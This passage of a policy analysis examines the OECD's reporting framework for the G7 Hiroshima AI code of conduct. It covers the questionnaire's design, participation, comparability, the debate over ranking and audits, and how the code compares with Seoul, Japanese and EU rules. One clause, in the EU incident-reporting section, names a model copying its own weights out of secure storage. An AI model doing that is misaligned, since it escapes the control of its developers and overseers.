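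The secretariat can apply the first three grounds from its own records. Only the last ground penalises a false report, and someone would have to investigate the company's conduct before the OECD could use it. The rules do not provide for an investigator, a complaints procedure, a standard of proof or a right of appeal. The penalty is the loss of a place on a web page, and it is unclear whether the OECD would also take down the report.

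### The design of version 1

The OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* has 39 questions in seven sections, each tied to particular actions of the code.

| Section | Actions of the code | Questions | Some of the subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Risk identification and evaluation | 1, 4, 6, 10 | 8 | Definitions of risk, testing, outside experts |
| 2. Risk management and information security | 1, 2, 4, 6, 10, 11 | 8 | Secure testing, copyright, privacy, model weights |
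| 3. Transparency reporting | 3, 4, 5, 10, 11 | 5 | Public documentation, sources of training data |
| 4. Governance and incident management | 2, 4, 5, 10, 11 | 8 | Staff training, records of incidents |
| 5. Content authentication and provenance | 7, 10 | 2 | Labels and watermarks |
| 6. Research and investment in safety | 1, 7, 8 | 4 | Safety research, social and environmental risks |
| 7. Human and global interests | 9 | 4 | Digital literacy, UN development goals |

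Companies answer almost entirely in their own words. The OECD marked only question 1d, on the use of incident reports, as a yes-or-no question. The open format suits organisations that work in different ways and lets a careful company explain how its procedures fit together. But two companies can answer the same question at such different lengths, and about such different things, that a reader can't compare their answers.

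Most of the questions concern what "your organization" does, and companies do not have to name a model. A developer with ten models can describe its general policy without revealing whether it applied that policy to the most powerful one. In *Feedback on a quiet revolution in AI transparency*, Arisa Ema of the University of Tokyo and colleagues describe interviews with 11 of the first 19 organisations to report. Some did not know whether to write about particular models or the whole company, and others were unsure whether to answer as a developer or as a deployer (an organisation that uses an AI application). The interviewers saw some value in this looseness because it allowed companies working with small or open-weight models to take part, but they warned that too much would make reports harder to compare.

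### What version 2.0 changed

By 1 May 2026, 25 organisations had reported. The OECD launched version 2.0 in Paris on 28 May, after a second pilot with organisations from seven countries. The OECD particularly wanted more small and medium-sized companies to take part. The new questionnaire, the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*, keeps the seven sections but has 31 numbered questions, many with several parts. The main changes are to who answers which questions, how they answer, and what they have to write about dangerous capabilities and AI agents.

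Respondents now begin by stating their role, and can choose more than one. Model developers build and train models, application developers turn models into products or services, and deployers use those products or services. All three groups fill in the same form, in which symbols beside each question show which roles are advised to answer it. For model developers, 30 of the 31 questions are marked, and for deployers 22, so the change saves much more work for a company that only uses AI than for one that makes it. Respondents can answer "not applicable" to many of the questions not marked for their role.

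Most answers now start with tick boxes, followed by space for an explanation. The 2024 draft also had tick boxes, with far fewer options, but version 1 dropped them. Question 2, on finding and evaluating risks, lists 17 practices, including internal red-teaming, public benchmarks and automated monitoring. Respondents can also name the tools and metrics they use, which links the reports to an OECD catalogue of such tools.

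Tick boxes make it easier to count how many companies use a practice, but also easier for a company to claim it, since one that red-teams a model for an afternoon can tick the same box as one that spends two months on it. A few options are hardly safeguards. Under lawful use of training data, for example, a developer can tick that its data preparation is "transformative" or that its training is a "non-consumptive use". Both phrases resemble arguments that AI companies make in their defence in American copyright disputes, and the public would learn little from a tick about what the company does to respect copyright.

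For safety, the most significant additions are the questions about thresholds, a practice that the code never recommended. In question 1, organisations can tick that they have set thresholds for dangerous capabilities that trigger extra safeguards. The examples include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and advanced autonomy. In question 1A, they have to explain how they decide when a severe risk would be "unreasonable" unless they reduced it. A threshold can be based on what a model can do or on how bad the harm would be. A company without formal thresholds can describe its policies or decision criteria instead, which makes the question easy to answer but at least lets readers see that the company has no formal thresholds.

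Question 14 is about agentic AI, meaning systems that can plan, act or use tools on their own. Organisations that develop or deploy such systems state which controls they apply. The options include limits on the tools an agent may use, human approval for sensitive actions, ways to interrupt the agent, and logs of what it did. Organisations can also answer "Not currently implemented". Other questions cover agents too, including those on emergency controls after release and on whether users learn that a system is acting on their behalf.

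Other additions come from outside the G7. The New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments supplied an option on testing models in several languages and a question about publishing statistics on AI use. The OECD also asks organisations for an optional estimate of the staff time and money they spend on compliance.

According to the Japanese Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' guide for companies preparing reports, *広島AIプロセス「報告枠組み」参加に向けた手引き* (2026), 57 organisations had pledged to use version 2.0 when it opened. The OECD's list (2026) included several European developers, such as Mistral AI, but not Anthropic or Google, both of which had reported under version 1. The OECD would use reports received by 1 September 2026 in its next review.

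### A worked example: testing before release

In question 1c of version 1, the OECD asks how an organisation tests a system before it leaves development. It took the wording from action 3 of the code, under which developers should publish the results of red-teaming that evaluated a system's "fitness for moving beyond the development stage". The OECD asks for the method instead of the results, so a developer can answer 1c completely without revealing anything its testers found. Red-teaming results come up only in question 3a, where companies state whether their public documents include them.

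The Japanese guide recommends that an answer to question 1c explain the testing methods and who does the testing. Its examples include red-teaming, stress tests with extreme inputs, checks for bias, and regression tests, which show whether an update has broken something that used to work. A company could copy several of these into its report without explaining how long the tests took or what result would have stopped a release.

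Fjordmark, an invented Danish company, develops a general-purpose model. It reports that six of its engineers spend three weeks trying to break each new model, that a named outside laboratory then tests whether the model can help with cyberattacks, and that the chief executive reads both sets of findings before approving the release. Fjordmark adds a link to its testing policy and ticks the attestation box. The secretariat confirms that Denmark is eligible, that Fjordmark has answered every question and that the link opens, then publishes the report.

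The secretariat would have caught a blank answer to 1c or a broken link in Fjordmark's report. A sentence such as "We test our models thoroughly in line with best practice" would pass, because it counts as an answer. Companies can also refer readers elsewhere, and one real report on the OECD's site answers 1c with a single sentence pointing to a section of the company's own "Transparency Hub". That section may contain a good deal of information, but the company can rewrite it at any time without submitting a new report.

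If Fjordmark's claim about the laboratory were false and no outsider had ever tested the model, the secretariat would still publish the report. The attestation might make a nervous employee hesitate, but it would not stop someone who was willing to lie or whose colleagues had misinformed them. The OECD could request the laboratory's findings as supporting information, but it would need a reason to suspect a problem.

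The false statement is most likely to be discovered after publication. The laboratory might see its name in the report and object, or a former employee might talk to a journalist. The OECD could then remove Fjordmark from the list. In some countries a regulator might also treat the false statement as deceptive advertising, under national law rather than the framework.

But if Fjordmark had written only that "independent experts" test its models, no laboratory would have recognised itself in the description, and there would be little for anyone to disprove. Precise answers are easier to prove false than vague ones, so a dishonest company has good reason to be vague. An honest company that gives details also risks more embarrassment than one that gives none.

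An answer can also become false after a company submits it. If Fjordmark cancels the outside tests two months after submitting its report, its attestation still holds, because it covers only the time of submission. The old answer could stay online until the next yearly update. The OECD could remove Fjordmark for conduct that conflicts with its report, but someone would first have to notice the conflict.

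Version 2.0 would make Fjordmark's original lie a little harder to tell. Under question 2, Fjordmark would tick "independent third-party red teaming" and state whether any national AI safety or security institute was involved. Falsely claiming that one was would be risky, since there are only a few such institutes and each knows which models it has tested. Question 2.A, the closest successor to 1c, is also more demanding. Fjordmark would have to explain who has the authority to deploy a model, what evidence that person needs, who else must approve the decision and which safeguards must be in place. The code gave little guidance on these matters. Neither version includes a question about whether a bad test result has ever delayed or stopped a release.

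## What companies reported and what the reports can show

By the end of November 2026 the OECD had published 60 reports, 25 under version 1 of its questionnaire and 35 under version 2.0. Studies and news stories give lower totals because new reports kept arriving after their authors had stopped counting. The publication dates on the OECD's list account for the differences:

| Date | Reports so far | What had changed |
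|---|---|---|
| End of April 2025 | 19 | First reports under version 1 |
| 28 May 2025 | 20 | TELUS Digital reported; the OECD analysed these 20 in September |
| 18 November 2025 | 24 | Milestone, Amazon, Hitachi and ABEJA reported; Bogen and colleagues studied these 24 |
| 29 December 2025 | 25 | Infosys sent the last report under version 1 |
| 2 October 2026 | 31 | First reports under version 2.0 (the count starts again) |
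| 19 November 2026 | 35 | Four small organisations reported |

The OECD says on one of its web pages that its 2025 analysis covered all 25 first-round reports. That can't be right, because five of them arrived after the analysis was published.

### Who reported and who stayed away

All 13 companies that had promised by February 2025 to use version 1 did so, although Amazon took until the end of October. For version 2.0, only about 20 of the more than 50 organisations that pledged in May 2026 had a report on the list by 30 November. The others, which include Mistral AI, SoftBank, Capgemini and the online retailer Zalando, can still report. About 15 reports came from organisations that had not pledged, among them Anthropic, NTT and Hitachi.

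Nine of the 25 organisations that reported in 2025 had not reported again by the end of November 2026. All nine had passed the OECD's 12-month limit, which is grounds for removal, but their old reports were still listed. The parent company of one of the nine, TELUS Digital, had sent a new report.

The record of the leading developers is mixed:

| Developer | Version 1 | Version 2.0, by 30 November 2026 |
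|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reported | Reported |
| Anthropic | Reported | Reported |
| Microsoft | Reported | Reported |
| Google | Reported | Probably reported |
| Amazon | Reported | Pledged, no report |
| Cohere | No report | Reported |
| Mistral AI | No report | Pledged, no report |
| Meta | No report | No report |
| xAI | No report | No report |

The doubt about Google comes from an American entry dated 2 October 2026 that doesn't name a company. Google's 2025 entry doesn't name one either, but Bogen and colleagues identify it as Google's in their appendix, so the newer entry is probably Google's too.

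Meta and Mistral AI did not report, although both had sat on the task force that advised on the questions and so must have known about the framework. Bogen and colleagues found that fewer than half of the task force's 17 members had reported by November 2025.

Three G7 countries, France, Italy and the United Kingdom, had no organizations reporting in the first round. Japan had nine, the United States seven, and Canada and Germany two each. The other five came from Denmark, India, Israel, Romania and South Korea. France held the G7 presidency in 2026 and hosted the launch of version 2.0. By November it had ten reports, more than any other country. Italy and the United Kingdom still had none, even though two Italian companies, iGenius and Leonardo, had helped with the questions.

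Most of the French newcomers use AI or build products with it. They include RATP, which runs much of the public transport in Paris, and Malt, a marketplace for freelancers. The OECD wanted wider participation and got it, but only one new participant, Cohere, develops large general-purpose models.

### What the first 20 reports described

The OECD working paper *How are AI developers managing risks?*, published on 25 September 2025, summarised the first 20 reports under the questionnaire's seven themes. Much of what the organisations described is ordinary corporate security applied to AI, such as encryption, penetration testing and real-time monitoring. Many also described red-teaming or using AI tools to test other AI systems.

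According to the OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*, a summary of the paper, larger technology firms tended to focus on risks to society as a whole and had more advanced ways of evaluating them. Developers of highly capable models described capability thresholds that trigger extra safeguards, although version 1 did not ask about thresholds. A few wrote about the security problems that artificial general intelligence might bring.

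Companies that serve consumers publish system cards, documents that set out what a model can do and how the developer tested it. Those that sell to other businesses mostly put this information in contracts, which the public doesn't see. Most organisations tell users when AI is involved. Only larger firms were trying out watermarks or similar technical marks, which action 7 of the code covers, and few had adopted them. Organisations commonly cooperated with universities and governments, but less often with civil society.

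The OECD summarised these findings more confidently than its evidence justified. In its press release, the OECD (2025) announced that leading developers "are taking significant steps" to make their systems more robust and secure. It based this on 20 organisations' descriptions of themselves, which nobody had checked. It also concluded that investment in safety research was growing and that governance efforts were expanding, but a single round of reports is weak evidence of change over time.

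Frank Hersey, a reporter for the regulatory news service MLex, noted in *A hint of an AI ‘Brussels effect’?* (2025) that the reports varied widely, which he attributed partly to the unstructured form. He also noted how many organisations named EU legislation as an influence on how they govern AI.

### Anthropic's answers and those of the smallest reporters

The first question in version 1 is how an organisation defines or classifies risks, "such as unreasonable risks", a phrase the code does not define. Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) answers this question in one sentence, which refers readers to the "Risk Identification" section of the company's Transparency Hub website. The report also answers the question on testing before release in one sentence, with a link to the "Internal and External Risk Assessments" section, which it cites in response to six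 different questions.

Of Anthropic's 39 answers, 33 do little more than direct the reader elsewhere. The other six contain some facts. All new staff learn about the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the dangers of more capable models. Anthropic publishes a system card or an addendum with each model release. It has signed an agreement with other members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to share information about threats and vulnerabilities.

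This approach is defensible, because a company that already publishes long documents about its models gains little by copying them into a form, and a website is easier to keep up to date. But the OECD's page holds no record of what Anthropic considered an unreasonable risk in April 2025. The system card Anthropic cited describes Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model it has since replaced.

Some of the smallest organisations wrote longer reports than much larger ones. MGOIT, a Romanian firm with fewer than 10 employees, submitted 22 pages, while Anthropic submitted 10. According to Bogen and colleagues, smaller developers often described risk assessment and testing in detail but wrote little about who was responsible for decisions. Some cited many standards, as if writing for an auditor, perhaps to seem more mature than their size would suggest. Others mixed useful information with advertising.

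Data Privacy and AI, a German consultancy that also has fewer than 10 employees, outlined in its nine-page report how it advises clients. Because it supports other people's AI projects, it can answer a question about testing a model before release by describing good practice, while a company that trains models has to describe its own conduct. The consultancy's answer may well look better as a result. TELUS Digital, which handles customer service and data work for other companies, submitted 43 pages, even though it marked several sections "not applicable" because it did not deploy advanced AI systems.

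### Why the reports are hard to compare

Two American policy organisations, the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology, published the most thorough study of the first round in January 2026. For it, Bogen and colleagues read the 24 reports available by late November 2025, surveyed people who work on AI and interviewed some who had designed or used the framework. The survey received 110 responses, and researchers were the largest group among those who gave an affiliation.

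Unlike earlier studies, the survey included people who had never reported. But the researchers found respondents through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, so the answers aren't representative of the AI industry or the public. About half of the respondents had heard of the framework but didn't know it in detail. Awareness is presumably far lower among people who don't follow AI policy.

The reports ran from 9 pages to 60, with Microsoft's the longest, and half had 17 pages or fewer. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten described both company-wide practices and particular models, and one concentrated on models. Eight wrote mainly as developers, six wrote mainly as deployers, and the rest took other approaches. About a third relied heavily on links, and about a third referred back to earlier answers instead of answering each question in full.

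Even when two reports cover the same topics, a reader can't easily tell which company tests its models more carefully. Most organisations didn't distinguish existing practices from planned or trial ones. They described red-teaming programmes but rarely included error rates or benchmark scores, so readers usually can't tell how much the programmes found.

The reports lack detail partly because many questions asked whether an organisation did something, but not what exactly it did. On privacy, for instance, companies tended to write that they had policies, but gave little detail about how they hide personal data in training material or prevent a model from disclosing what users type. The researchers also learned little from the answers on accountability about how companies assign responsibility.

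Bogen and colleagues noticed that some developers of the largest models gave less detail than other firms and steered readers to documents the developers control, even though these companies face the most public scrutiny and have the most staff available to answer questions. Large business software companies were more forthcoming and described safety teams and automated testing at length. Telecommunications firms mostly explained how AI fits into their existing systems for ethics, security and legal review, and said little about the risks particular to frontier models.

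This makes gaps in the reports hard to interpret. A company that leaves out how it tests for a danger may not test for it, may consider the method secret, or may have understood the question differently. Bogen and colleagues want the OECD to publish examples of good answers and set some minimum expectations, such as explaining whether safety teams are independent of product teams and who can overrule whom when a risk is high. Version 2.0 partly covers this with a question about who has the authority to deploy a model.

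### What the reporters said they gained

Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi (2025), in *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework*, also asked people at 11 companies that reported early why the companies had submitted reports. The interviews took place online in April and May 2025 and lasted 30 to 45 minutes. Seven of the companies were Japanese, and the others were Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce. The interviewees spoke on condition of anonymity and for themselves, not their employers.

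The companies wrote for different readers. Some wanted recognition from the OECD and G7 governments, and others wanted to influence national regulators or show that they were ready for new laws. Companies that sell to businesses wrote for clients who might consult the report before signing a contract. Others wrote for consumers, shareholders or students looking for jobs. This explains much of the variation in length and style, since an engineer and a student need different explanations. Ema and colleagues suggest that each organisation state at the top of its report whom it is for.

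Many interviewees said that preparing the report had been useful inside their company. Someone had to collect answers from several departments, and those departments had to agree on the company's practice. The OECD also found that reporting had clarified roles and improved communication between technical, legal and executive teams, benefits that several participants had not expected. Some companies could reuse published material, while others had to gather new information. Several Japanese firms found it hard to explain the project to the departments whose help they needed.

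A case study of the Japanese telecommunications group NTT in Tokyo College's *HAIP Handbook* (2026) gives an idea of the attitude among committed participants. Muneki Nemoto of NTT says that the group has appointed joint chief AI officers and treats managing AI risk as an area where companies should cooperate rather than compete.

Both studies include plausible accounts of internal benefits, but these come from people who had spent weeks on a report or persuaded their bosses to approve it, and who had reason to believe the effort was worthwhile. Ema and colleagues could not interview eight of the first 19 organisations, including Anthropic and all the smallest reporters. Better organisation within a company also does not necessarily make its models safer, and the interviews were not designed to show whether reporting has led companies to change what they do.

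### The dispute over ranking and outside audits

On 3 June 2025 Ema and colleagues held a meeting at the University of Tokyo for government officials, academics and the companies they had interviewed. They presented criteria for evaluating the reports and a sample ranking. Some participants objected strongly. The OECD later recorded the same opposition among participants, who argued that a ranking could penalise honesty and deter organisations from taking part.

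The objection about honesty is that a company can lose marks for admitting an unsolved problem but avoid this by writing in generalities. If journalists or investors used the scores, careful companies would learn to write vaguely or would stop reporting. Ema and colleagues accept much of this. They cite Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being reliable once people try to do well on it, and add that a fair judgement must consider a company's industry and cultural setting. They would rather give companies credit for openness when they report.

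Companies accept some comparison but resist having someone else publish a score. Business at OECD, the group that represents business at the OECD, welcomed a common format in its *Statement on the G7 Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework (HAIP)* (2025) because the format could make companies' measures easier to compare. The group also stressed that reporting was voluntary and "at the discretion of individual organizations".

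Bogen and colleagues argue for stronger comparison on commercial grounds, since a company with excellent safety practices gets little reward for reporting if customers can't tell its report from a mediocre one. They also suspect that some companies may resist comparison because it would expose their weaknesses. A business choosing between two AI suppliers will compare them anyway, but for now it has to use reports that cover different things.

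The opponents of ranking have the better argument on version 1. A score would have compared a tiny consultancy with OpenAI, and would partly have reflected how long each report was and who it was written for. Their argument is weaker for version 2.0, because organisations now state their role and tick the same boxes, so a reader could reasonably compare model developers with one another. The prediction that companies would leave is harder to judge, because it comes from the companies themselves and nobody has tested it.

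Ema and colleagues call checking the accuracy of reports a "fundamental prerequisite" but suggest that outside audits could take place under some other scheme. That would suit companies that see the framework as a gesture of goodwill, but the OECD's list would still contain claims that the secretariat has not checked.

Bogen and colleagues propose the modest step of having organisations state whether an independent body has audited any part of their report and, if so, who did it, when, and what they found. Readers could then separate the claims that an outsider had examined from those that rest on the company's word. The main objection to ranking is that it punishes companies for admitting weaknesses, and an audit that confirms a weakness doesn't do that. Cost is a fairer objection, especially for firms with fewer than 10 employees, but any firm could answer that it had not been audited.

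Google, Microsoft and Amazon give money to Brookings, and Joshua Meltzer, a member of the research team, has since joined Amazon Web Services. These ties probably did not weaken the audit proposal much, because it goes further than most of the reporting companies wanted.

### Which risks companies acknowledge

Another way to judge the reports is to look at which dangers companies name in public. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a study led from the research group MIT FutureTech, examined documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies. The sample included the 100 with the highest market value in December 2025 and another 100 drawn at random from the next 900. The 539 documents were mostly annual reports, policies and statements of AI principles, along with any Hiroshima AI Process reports the researchers found.

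A language model searched passages for 24 types of risk, and a human reviewer checked every classification. The researchers counted a company as acknowledging a risk if it publicly recognised that the risk existed or was relevant, even if it described no response. They also emailed the companies they could reach, inviting corrections, and 16 replied.

Among the 100 largest companies, 32 acknowledged no AI risk. For the largest 1,000, the researchers estimate the share at 62 percent, plus or minus about eight points. Companies named discrimination most often, followed by weapons and cyberattacks, fraud, loss of privacy and the effect on creative work. None of the top 100 acknowledged the risk that AI could concentrate power in a few hands, or that competition could lead developers to neglect safety. The 272 experts the team had surveyed separately ranked both among the most severe risks up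 to 2030.

The researchers found no correlation between how severe experts expected a risk to be and how many companies acknowledged it. Companies did tend to mention risks that experts thought their industry was vulnerable to, but the companies most responsible for dealing with a risk were no more likely than others to acknowledge it.

The figures most relevant to the G7's code are those for the 13 companies in the top 100 that make general-purpose AI. They include Alphabet, Alibaba and Meta, which has never reported to the OECD. Eleven acknowledged the risk of discrimination, but only two acknowledged misalignment, the risk that an AI system acts against the goals of its designers or users. On average, the 13 companies acknowledged about eight of the 24 risks, nearly three times as many as the top 100 as a whole.

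The study provides limited evidence about frontier developers. It leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic because their shares did not trade on a stock exchange. It also excludes documents about individual models, such as system cards, where developers usually discuss dangerous capabilities and misalignment. Alphabet could have written at length about such a risk in a model's documentation and still have been counted as not mentioning it. The study is better evidence about what large companies tell investors and the public in general documents than about what developers know.

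Saeri and colleagues think version 2.0 of the reporting framework improves on the first, especially in its structured answers, separation of roles, and questions on agents and thresholds. Their main criticism is that the OECD still does not ask organisations which AI risks they are exposed to, or which safeguard deals with which risk, so a company can describe how it finds and manages risks without naming any. They found the same gap in companies' own documents, where 71 of the top 100 companies reported some measure against AI risk but rarely linked it to a particular risk.

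The missing link matters because a safeguard only makes sense in relation to a danger. A developer might tick the box for human approval of sensitive actions, which helps to control an AI agent but doesn't stop a user asking the same model for advice on making a pathogen. A reader can't tell from the ticks alone whether the developer considered that kind of misuse.

Saeri and colleagues propose that all large companies report on a small common set of risks, and add others according to their industry and their role in AI. A bank that uses AI agents would report on cyberattacks, fraud, and the ways several agents can fail together. The researchers argue that reporting need not reveal weak points to attackers, because a company can acknowledge a risk without describing its defences. They add that American listed companies already have to explain in public how they manage cybersecurity.

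In its next review, the OECD should be able to count how many developers use outside testers or set thresholds, which was hard to do with the first round's essays. But the form has no question about whether developers consider their own models capable of helping with a biological weapon, so the OECD won't be able to count how many do.

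## Whether the code changed company conduct or law

A company that reports careful testing to the OECD may have tested just as carefully before the G7 published the code in October 2023. Strong evidence that the code changed a company's conduct would show that the company began a practice after that date, that no earlier promise or law already called for it, and preferably that the company gave the code as its reason. Hardly any public evidence meets all of these conditions.

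It is difficult even to say when the code could have started to affect a particular company. The European Commission's launch statement, *Commission Welcomes G7 Leaders' Agreement on Guiding Principles*, included a promise to announce the first signatories "in the near future". Fifteen months later, the OECD listed 13 companies that would use the reporting framework, but agreeing to fill in a questionnaire is not quite the same as agreeing to follow the code.

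### Other promises from the same period

In July 2023, three months before the code, seven American developers, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made voluntary commitments at the White House. They promised to test models before release, protect model weights and publish what their models could and could not do. For these companies, the code mostly repeated earlier promises. In May 2024, 16 developers accepted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at an AI summit in Seoul. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with the binding AI Act, followed in July 2025. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), 13 independent experts developed it with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders.

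One way to compare the effects of these texts is to look at safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous capabilities that would trigger extra safeguards and what the developer will do if those safeguards are not good enough. Outsiders can see whether and when a company has published one.

| Text | Did it call for a safety framework? | Who published one |
|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | No | Anthropic, September 2023 |
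| G7 code, October 2023 | Only for risk management policies, without thresholds | OpenAI, December 2023 |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Yes, by February 2025 | Google DeepMind, days before the summit; Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI, February 2025 |
| EU code of practice, July 2025 | Yes, with notice to the regulator | Most leading developers already had one |

OpenAI is the only developer in the table whose dates could fit an effect of the G7 code, and the fit is poor because it had announced that it was working on such a policy a few days before the G7 published the code.

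The Seoul commitments have a much better claim to having changed company conduct. Companies promised to publish frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds they had set. The G7 code sets no deadline and includes no promise to halt development or deployment. Meta and xAI are the most informative cases. Neither has reported to the OECD, yet both published frameworks around the time of the Paris summit, presumably because they had signed a promise with a deadline. Seoul doesn't deserve all the credit, since Anthropic and OpenAI had written their frameworks earlier and the Seoul commitments in effect extended the practice to the rest of the industry.

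The EU then put the frameworks under regulatory oversight. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the code of practice for the most capable models, a company that signs must define and justify tiers of risk, and estimate when one of its models will pass the highest tier its models have reached so far. It must also approve the framework internally at least two weeks before putting the model on the market, and notify the AI Office.

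### What developers credit to the code

Among the leading developers, Anthropic came closest to crediting the code with influencing its conduct. In *Thoughts on the US Executive Order, G7 Code of Conduct* (2023), published six days after the code, the company wrote that the code "will inform our development and deployment practices, alongside the White House Commitments". This was a statement of intent, and it gave equal weight to those commitments, an earlier set of promises that Anthropic thought the code had built on. Anthropic also already had its own Responsible Scaling Policy, which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had just presented at the UK's AI summit. The company hoped governments would treat the policy as a prototype for regulation, so ideas were evidently travelling from companies to governments as well as the other way.

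Anthropic used similar language in 2025 when it said it intended to sign the EU code of practice, claiming that the code advanced values the company had long championed. Companies have good reason to say that a new code matches what they already do, so such statements are poor evidence that either code changed their conduct.

Smaller, less well-known reporting companies gave a little more detail. Tokyo College's *Building Trust through AI Governance and Transparency* describes a November 2025 event at which eight reporting companies spoke for about a minute each. Naohiro Furukawa, who had handled AI governance alone at the Japanese company ABEJA since 2020, said that some of the OECD's questions were hard to answer and made him notice things he had overlooked. This is the closest the account comes to showing a causal effect, though it doesn't show that ABEJA fixed what he noticed.

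Most of the others described taking stock of what they already did. Rakuten, an online retailer, found that it could extend many of its existing IT controls to AI. Koichi Takagi of the telecommunications company KDDI replaced "your organization" in each question with KDDI's name and had ChatGPT draft the answers. He said this worked because a report mainly rearranges information the company has already published. If so, reporting changed how KDDI presented its practices but probably not the practices themselves.

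NTT said that more institutional investors had contacted it, which is a commercial benefit. NEC joined partly because it expected the talks to align with future Japanese policy and wanted policymakers to hear from industry early, which was an attempt to influence the rules.

The organisers wanted to recruit more reporters, and Japanese government bodies supported the event, so the speakers had reason to be enthusiastic. Yet none of them described a model they had delayed or a safeguard they had added because of the code. Hersey noticed EU legislation in the reports, which suggests that it was another influence.

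The published reports are the one thing that clearly would not exist without the Hiroshima AI Process.

### Japanese law and guidelines

The clearest route from the code into government texts is through Japan, whose parliament passed an AI law in May 2025. Article 13 of the Government of Japan's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization* (2025) requires the national government to draw up guidelines "in accordance with the purport of the international norms", and Article 17 commits it to helping write such norms. The Act does not mention the Hiroshima AI Process.

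Japan's Artificial Intelligence Strategic Headquarters, a cabinet body led by the prime minister, issued its *Guideline for Ensuring the Appropriateness of Research & Development and Utilization* on 19 December 2025. The headquarters wants companies that develop or provide AI to use international norms, and a footnote gives the G7 code and the principles for all AI actors as examples. Another footnote recommends the reporting framework for managing risk, alongside ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. The code's influence on the guideline is documented, since the guideline cites it by name.

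It has little legal force, though. The guideline is meant to encourage "voluntary and proactive efforts". Under the Act, companies must cooperate with government measures but face no penalty if they don't. The government can investigate cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and give companies guidance and advice. According to Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan*, a lawyers' guide, the government may also publish the name of a company that violates its obligations. The Act does not explicitly mention naming companies, so this power probably rests on a general phrase about "other necessary measures". It is doubtful that ignoring the G7 code would count as a violation.

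Japan also has more detailed guidelines for business, dating from April 2024. The 2025 revision added the reporting framework to the passage on the G7 code, according to the Japanese law firm Anderson Mori & Tomotsune (2025). The March 2026 revision weakened that passage. Developers of advanced AI "should comply with" the code in the 2025 text, but "are encouraged to refer to" it in the 2026 text (Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications and Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, *AI Guidelines for Business*, 2026).

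The same revision that gave the detailed code less weight extended the shorter G7 text, the principles for all AI actors, to more companies. The ministries had previously applied these principles to businesses involved in advanced AI. The guidelines now say that anyone who develops, provides or uses any AI system in business should follow them. The government probably made the changes for consistency, because its December guideline, which is voluntary throughout, committed it to revising its other AI guidelines to match. The business guidelines had no legal force before or after the revision, so developers' legal obligations are unchanged, but Japan, which created the process, has loosened its wording at home.

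### The EU and everyone else

In *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, Laura Caroli writes that the EU's AI Act "is inspired by" the G7 code. She worked on the Act in the European Parliament, so her claim deserves attention, but the code can have influenced only a small part of the law. The Commission proposed the Act in 2021, and negotiators reached political agreement on 8 December 2023, less than six weeks after the G7 published the code. The code could have affected the late bargaining over general-purpose models, but not the bans or the rules on high-risk uses, which were already in the proposal.

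The EU's AI law may well have influenced the code, rather than the reverse, because the EU helped write the code while it was negotiating the law.

The EU's code of practice, written in 2024 and 2025, is a better candidate for G7 influence because the experts who led the drafting had access to the G7 text. Article 56 of the AI Act requires the drafting to take "international approaches" into account. The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) gives standards or metrics from AI safety institutes and standard-setting organisations as examples of these approaches, but does not include the G7 code. The opening statement of the Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* again refers to international approaches in general.

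The finished chapter on safety and the G7 code share many measures, including outside testing, protection of model weights, defences against insiders and records of incidents. But the White House commitments and the companies' own frameworks also contained many of these measures, so the similarity doesn't show which document drew on which.

The G7 code's influence on other laws is also uncertain. California's 2025 frontier AI law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state. The code touches on both subjects, but the frameworks that companies published around the Seoul commitments are a much closer model for the law.

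The G7 code has had little visible effect on technical standards so far. ISO/IEC 42001 came out in December 2023 after years of drafting, too soon for the code to have influenced it. In 2025 Habuka and Socol de la Osa were still proposing ways to build the G7's principles into national standards, which suggests that governments had not yet done much of this. The EU's harmonised standards for general-purpose models are still unfinished, and the first draft of the EU's code of practice described that code as a bridge until they arrive.

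### Reporting a serious incident

The difference between the G7 code and EU law is easiest to see in a single duty. Both texts cover the reporting of incidents:

| | G7 code | EU law and code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Organisations that choose to follow the code | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk |
| Who must be told | Nobody in particular; public authorities "as appropriate" | The AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
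| How soon | No deadline | 2 to 15 days after the company learns of its model's involvement |
| Follow-up | Encouragement to keep records | Updates at least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident |
| Cost of a breach | None under the code | A fine of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The EU's safety chapter sets reporting deadlines according to the harm. A company has two days to report if its model led to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. It has five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, which includes a model copying its own weights out of secure storage. It has ten days for a death and fifteen for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. A company must report an incident even if it only reasonably suspects that its model was involved.

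Article 55 of the AI Act contains the legal duty to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The deadlines are in the code of practice, which companies can decline to sign. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board determined General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*, the Commission and the Board accepted the code on 1 August 2025 as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. A company that has not signed must still report, and must show by other means that it reports quickly enough. The Commission can fine a company for breaking the Act, so missing one of the code's deadlines matters mainly as evidence of undue delay.

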